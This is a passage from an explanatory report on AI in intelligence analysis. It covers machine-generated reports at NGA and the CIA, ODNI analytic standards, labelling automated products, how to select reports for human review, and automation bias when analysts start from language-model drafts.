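Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed about 463,000 women in Germany whose radiologists could choose whether to use AI. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't. Because the radiologists made the choice, differences between the women or the radiologists may account for some of the gap. When a radiologist called an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Because the alert came after the radiologist had formed an opinion, it could catch a miss with less risk of the software influencing the first reading. This arrangement is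 also worth copying in intelligence work. An analyst could search a port first, then see the model's boxes only where they differed from the analyst's own.

### Whose performance the numbers describe

None of the imagery experiments described above compared professional imagery analysts with and without cues. The 1997 radar study used base volunteers, and the Missouri study used mostly students. Students are a reasonable guide to how quickly people can reject obvious false alarms, but a poor guide to how an analyst who has spent ten years on one country's navy would judge a doubtful detection. The meta-analysis suggests that this kind of expertise makes combining people and machines worthwhile.

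The 84% for soldiers and 60% for Maven concern military users, but they became public through press reports that gave little detail. The speed and staffing figures come from the armed forces and NGA, which have an interest in Maven's success, or from researchers repeating those organizations' figures. Tests of SAIP and the newer Missouri method come from their developers and measure software.

Professional analysts do sometimes take part in research. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis*, thank analysts from British, American and international agencies for supporting their expert evaluation. Van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht (2021), in *Teaming up with information agents*, built a Dutch test tool in which a person alone, software alone, or both together work on the same intelligence problem. They were still planning the evaluation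 at the time. Imagery lacks a test that compares these three conditions.

Such a test need not be large. Suppose uncued analysts find 84% of frigates and cues would raise this to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an agency would need about 490 frigates in each condition, or roughly 60 port pictures with eight frigates each. At forty minutes a picture, reading them once with cues and once without would take about 80 hours. The team of six in the earlier example, with 30 hours a day in total, could do it in under three days. Different analysts would have to do the cued and uncued readings of each picture, so that nobody remembered the answers. Because frigates in the same picture share weather and lighting, the test would again need somewhat more pictures. Testing the software alone would take no analyst time. The most demanding part would be establishing how many frigates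 were really there, especially under netting.

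## What happens when the machine also writes or sends the report?

An analyst who works with cues still decides what goes into the report. An agency can skip that decision and send the software's findings straight to the reader as a machine-generated product.

Having the machine write and send the report is technically a small step. In the port example, the model had drawn its ten boxes by about 11:00. Software could have counted them, put the number into a fixed sentence and sent it at 11:01, 79 minutes before the analyst's report went out. But the sentence "Ten frigates were at the northern piers" would have been wrong, because four boxes held other ships and two frigates had no box.

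Software could correct the count if developers had tested the model at similar ports. With a precision of 60% and a recall of 75% in those tests, the sum would be

estimated frigates = boxes × precision ÷ recall = 10 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 8

That happens to be exactly right, because the invented picture matches the invented averages. But the software couldn't show the reader which ships were the frigates. The report would also leave out the fuel trucks, the only thing that had changed that week, because the model detects only frigates.

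### NGA's notice

NGA already sends out products of this kind. In June 2025 Whitworth, then its director, said that the agency puts a frame with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around each one, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 members of the US intelligence community to do this routinely. He wanted readers, including combatant commanders, the defence secretary and the president, to know that no person had touched the product, so that they could weigh the risk and ask questions.

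The notice also includes a matrix that separates machine exploitation of the image from machine dissemination of the product. The distinction is useful because the two steps fail in different ways.

| Who read the image | Who sent the product | Main risk for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Analyst | The analyst misread the image |
| Analyst | Software | The findings are a person's, but the product may be old, a duplicate or meant for someone else |
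| Software | Analyst | A ferry counts as a frigate, unless the sender also checked the image |
| Software | Software | Either kind of error, with nobody in a position to notice |

An analyst who sends out a machine's reading may look like a safeguard, but sending a product doesn't require opening the image.

Whitworth called the labelled products "100 percent machine-generated", but a matrix would hardly be needed if machines had done every step of every product. NGA wouldn't release a picture of the notice or its full wording, so outsiders can't tell how it describes products that both people and machines worked on. A spokesperson said that software fills in the notice from information about each product. If an analyst only glanced at the port image and the software logged that as a human reading, the count would go out with the wrong notice.

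Whitworth didn't mention an error rate either. The frigate model's precision was 60% at the naval port and zero in the fishing harbour, but the same words would appear around reports from both places. Adding a line with the model's test results for that kind of place would help the reader more than knowing that a machine was involved.

### The CIA's first automated report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) gives the fullest account of his speech. Other outlets described the report in stronger terms. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico's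 account, calls it "fully autonomous".

These descriptions could refer to quite different things. The report would still be AI-generated, but not autonomous, if a person chose the question, picked the sources and read the result before release. The published accounts leave out the report's subject, readers and sources, whether anyone checked it, and how it compared with an analyst's work on the same question. The speech is good evidence that the CIA has tried this, but it doesn't show how well it went.

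The CIA plans to build AI "co-workers" into its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. Ellis said they wouldn't do analysts' thinking for them but would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Key judgements are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, so drafting them is hard to separate from thinking. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

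Public statements since then have mostly been about speed. In June 2026 a presidential memo pushed the national-security agencies to move faster on AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In September, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) described changes at the CIA and other agencies to support rapid adoption.

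### The written standards

US analysts work under written standards that grew out of the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces the standards to a 2004 law. That law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. The current rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Three of its requirements matter most here.

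- Sourcing: analysts should identify the sources and methods behind a judgement and describe what affects their quality, including possible deception.
- Uncertainty: analysts should state how likely something is and why they are unsure. Each term has a fixed range, so "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%.
- Evidence and judgement: readers should be able to tell what the intelligence shows from what the analyst assumes or concludes.

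Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. People find even this hard to apply. The National Intelligence University found that the 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels without defining them, and that agencies then used them inconsistently.

Under ODNI's directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge or reject what it produces. Agencies must register their models, audit their AI periodically and, as far as practicable, keep a trail from input data to results. They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for instance with a watermark. NGA's notice fits this rule. But agencies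 can omit the warning for operational or security reasons, which might well apply to some secret reports.

The AI directive requires agencies to design AI, "when relevant", so that their staff can meet the analytic standards, which the directive doesn't repeat. This requirement makes sense for a tool that an analyst uses, but it leaves open who meets the standards when a report goes out before anyone has read it.

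ODNI's public list of current rules, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes the directive. More rules may follow, since ODNI was working on a further framework for AI adoption in early 2026, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

### Which standards an automated report can meet

Analysts apply the standards according to each product's purpose and sources, so nobody expects a ship count to cover the region's future. Even a short automated report can partly meet some of the standards.

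| Standard | What software can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | List the image, its time, the model version and the threshold | Suspect that someone staged the scene |
| Uncertainty | Attach error rates from tests | Decide whether the tests fit this place |
| Evidence and judgement | Keep detections and conclusions in separate fields | Answer for the conclusions |
| Alternatives | List the next most likely types of object | Think of an explanation that isn't on the list |
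| Change | Compare the result with earlier reports | Decide whether the change matters |

Sourcing is the easiest part, and software may do it better than a hurried analyst. The rules for citing AI are still developing. Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for citing open-source and commercial data, including AI-powered services. A model that reads classified satellite images is a different case. Ellis said that CIA analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what they learn with AI, according to The Cipher Brief.

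Uncertainty looks easy because a model already produces a number, but the number may be misleading. Suppose a warship detector gives a ship a score of 0.87, and its developers calibrated the scores on test pictures in which half the ships were warships. The detector is now working in a commercial harbour where only 2% are. If the ships otherwise resemble those in the test, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a warship = (0.87 ÷ 0.13) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.14

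which is a probability of about 12%. Software that copied the score into a report would call the ship "very likely" a warship, when the correct term would be "very unlikely". Developers can build this correction in, but they have to know roughly how common warships are in each harbour.

Accountability is harder to automate. Under ODNI's accuracy standard, the message a reader receives should be "the one the analyst intended to send". A fixed sentence can meet this standard because somebody wrote it. A named officer could approve the wording "Software marked ten objects as frigates; nobody has checked them" and answer for every report that uses it, without seeing each image. When a language model writes free text, nobody has intended the message until a person reads it and agrees. If the model wrote that the frigates were preparing to leave and they stayed, an officer could explain why the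 agency had used the model but probably not why the model had reached that conclusion.

Practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief accept that models can produce reasoning, often fluently, but argue that this reasoning isn't a reliable record of why the model reached its conclusion. They therefore use AI to handle volume and leave judgement to analysts. They also suggest recording each judgement as the analyst made it and scoring it once the outcome is clear, for example with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

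An agency could score automated reports in the same way. The scores would show whether a chain's reports deserve trust on average, which may matter more to a commander than an explanation of a single report. Scoring works only if the agency eventually learns the truth, and it often won't for a missile launcher in a forest.

### What senior officials wanted to know

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, examined how analysts should tell senior officials about uncertainty in "AI-enriched intelligence". The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the British government, commissioned it together with the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. Sixteen senior officials then worked through an invented election-security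 crisis, using results from an imaginary classification model.

The officials scrutinised the AI results much more than they usually would other intelligence. They were readier to believe that AI had identified an event than that it had worked out the cause, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. AI results alone were enough for them to start an investigation but not to take high-stakes action. They would trust automated ship counts fairly well, since a count identifies what is there without explaining why.

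Technical detail helped some officials but kept others from speaking up. A minority asked how developers had trained and tested the model, and the people with technical knowledge led the discussion. One participant who knew little about AI "just didn’t feel confident enough to make a decision".

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. Write guidance with standard terms for AI-related uncertainty and a threshold for mentioning AI at all.
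2. Keep the main report readable for everyone, with technical details available on request.
3. Find out what training analysts need.
4. Train decision makers in the basics of AI.
5. Offer short expert briefings before important decisions that rest on AI.
6. Set up formal accreditation for AI systems used in analysis.

They don't think every use of AI needs a label. If software only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could clutter the report, and describing a tool in detail could lead readers to give it too much weight. In most cases, participants thought it would be enough to state that analysts had used AI. That advice works only if an analyst has already examined the error rates and allowed for them, so it doesn't apply to a report produced without an analyst.

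The study also proposes that analysts condense technical measures such as precision and recall into the model's accuracy and past consistency, then combine those two into one confidence rating. A busy minister can use a single rating, but a model that is right 80% of the time in every season could get a similar rating to one that is right 95% of the time in summer and 35% in snow. A commander planning for January needs to know which model produced the report.

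The exercise had only 16 participants and one scenario, and people may behave more carefully when researchers are watching. It also covered only strategic decisions, not tactical ones, where machine detections are most common. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. They are probably right, but familiarity alone wouldn't make the reports more accurate.

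### Which reports a person should check

One option is to label automated reports and release them all. The main advantage is speed, since a commander who needs a position now may prefer an unchecked report to a checked one that arrives too late. The weakness is that readers have to check the reports themselves, often without the image or the training to interpret it.

The opposite position is that a person should review every report. Suppose an agency produces automated reports on 1,000 sites a day. At forty minutes each, the time the analyst needed for the port, the reviews would take about 667 hours a day and require about 133 analysts reviewing for five hours each. If the agency required these reviews without hiring the analysts, it would probably get very quick approvals. That would be worse than labeling the reports as unreviewed, because readers would think someone had checked them.

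Whitworth's position was between these. He said in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, "a human needs to double check", although he introduced this with "may". If this were a firm rule, analysts would check every report in those three areas and software could release the rest.

But Whitworth also told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that targeting, warning and safety of navigation are the three things to remember about NGA's mission. A rule covering everything done for those purposes would cover much of what the agency does, but if it covers only obviously urgent reports, someone has to recognise the urgency first. The port report would have looked routine to software because the count was similar to the day before. Only the analyst saw the fuel trucks that made it a possible warning.

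An agency could choose which reports analysts review by place as well as by content. In the 1,000-site example, analysts might review 30 critical sites every day, 20 more where the count was unusual and ten picked at random. These 60 reviews would take 40 hours, which eight analysts could manage. The random reviews would give the agency a rough error rate for the unchecked reports, which it could print on the label. This seems to be the best available arrangement, as long as the list of critical sites doesn't shrink whenever analysts are busy.

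Whitworth didn't want model accreditation to become a slow central process in which "everyone sits and waits", according to ExecutiveGov, and preferred to train the military commands to accredit models themselves. This would get models into use sooner, but the commands approving a model's unreviewed reports might also be the ones that need those reports most urgently.

### Whether readers would ignore the label

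One objection to labeling machine-written reports is that a commander who gets fifty a day with the same label will soon pay it no more attention than the classification marking at the top of the page. Labels are also easily lost when people copy information. If someone types "ten frigates" into a briefing slide without the label and the slide goes to a second headquarters, readers there will take the number for an analyst's finding.

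The British exercise is some evidence against this, because the officials noticed the AI origin and became more cautious. But they were discussing one case at length in a study about AI. No public study has measured how officers respond to NGA's notice after a year of seeing it.

A label is also useful to people and software further along the chain. An all-source analyst can look for a second source before relying on an unchecked count. Developers can keep unchecked detections out of the training data. If NGA discovers that a model version miscounts ships in snow, staff can find every report it produced and correct them. These uses require the label to be part of the data and stay with the number in any database, not just appear as a frame around the page. The AI directive's rule on traceability is meant to ensure this.

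Labels can also vary, which gives readers a reason to look at them. A label such as "Unchecked; about 4 in 10 of these detections are wrong at this site" is harder to ignore than a standard phrase, and readers can use it to decide when to ask for an analyst.

### When the analyst starts from a machine's draft

Language models will probably draft far more reports for analysts to sign, as in the arrangement Ellis described. This could save a lot of time. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 American estimate that AI support with tasks such as transcription and research could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year.

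In June 2026 a research note in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, warned that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Models can also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. An analyst short of time may accept a draft uncritically, and the job changes from interpreting the evidence to judging whether the draft's account is good enough. The note recommends separating AI contributions from human ones, describing the prompts, using several models to avoid steering analysts towards a single answer, and keeping audit logs.

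The note presents an argument and doesn't test it on analysts, though the argument is consistent with research on automation bias. The port example shows how the problem could arise. The analyst's records contain eight frigates, with fuel trucks beside three of them. A language model might write, "Three frigates are refuelling ahead of a probable departure." The trucks are evidence, the refuelling is an inference, and the departure is a judgement that imagery alone can't support. Because the sentence reads smoothly, an analyst who checked only whether there were trucks beside three frigates could miss the unsupported judgement.

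A "co-worker" that compares drafts with the analytic standards could flag errors such as a missing source, or a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. It would have more trouble finding a correctly placed "probable" that no analysis supports. Reviewers may also lose a useful clue, because a draft without caveats used to suggest that the analyst hadn't thought about uncertainty, and a language model can add caveats to any draft.

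Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst writing in the same journal, sees a greater need for change than for caution. *Software-Defined Intelligence* argues that customers' demands are growing and that the agencies risk becoming obsolete if they don't change how they work. This is a fair point about drafting in particular, since much of it is routine and time spent on wording leaves an analyst less time for the pictures.

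Agencies can get much of the saving even if the analyst writes the main judgement and its likelihood, in a sentence or two, before the model drafts the rest. Software could link each sentence of the draft to the observation behind it and highlight any sentence that has none. In the port example, it would highlight "refuelling" and "departure". If the analyst changed the main judgement after reading the draft, the agency would have a record of both versions and could later check which was right.
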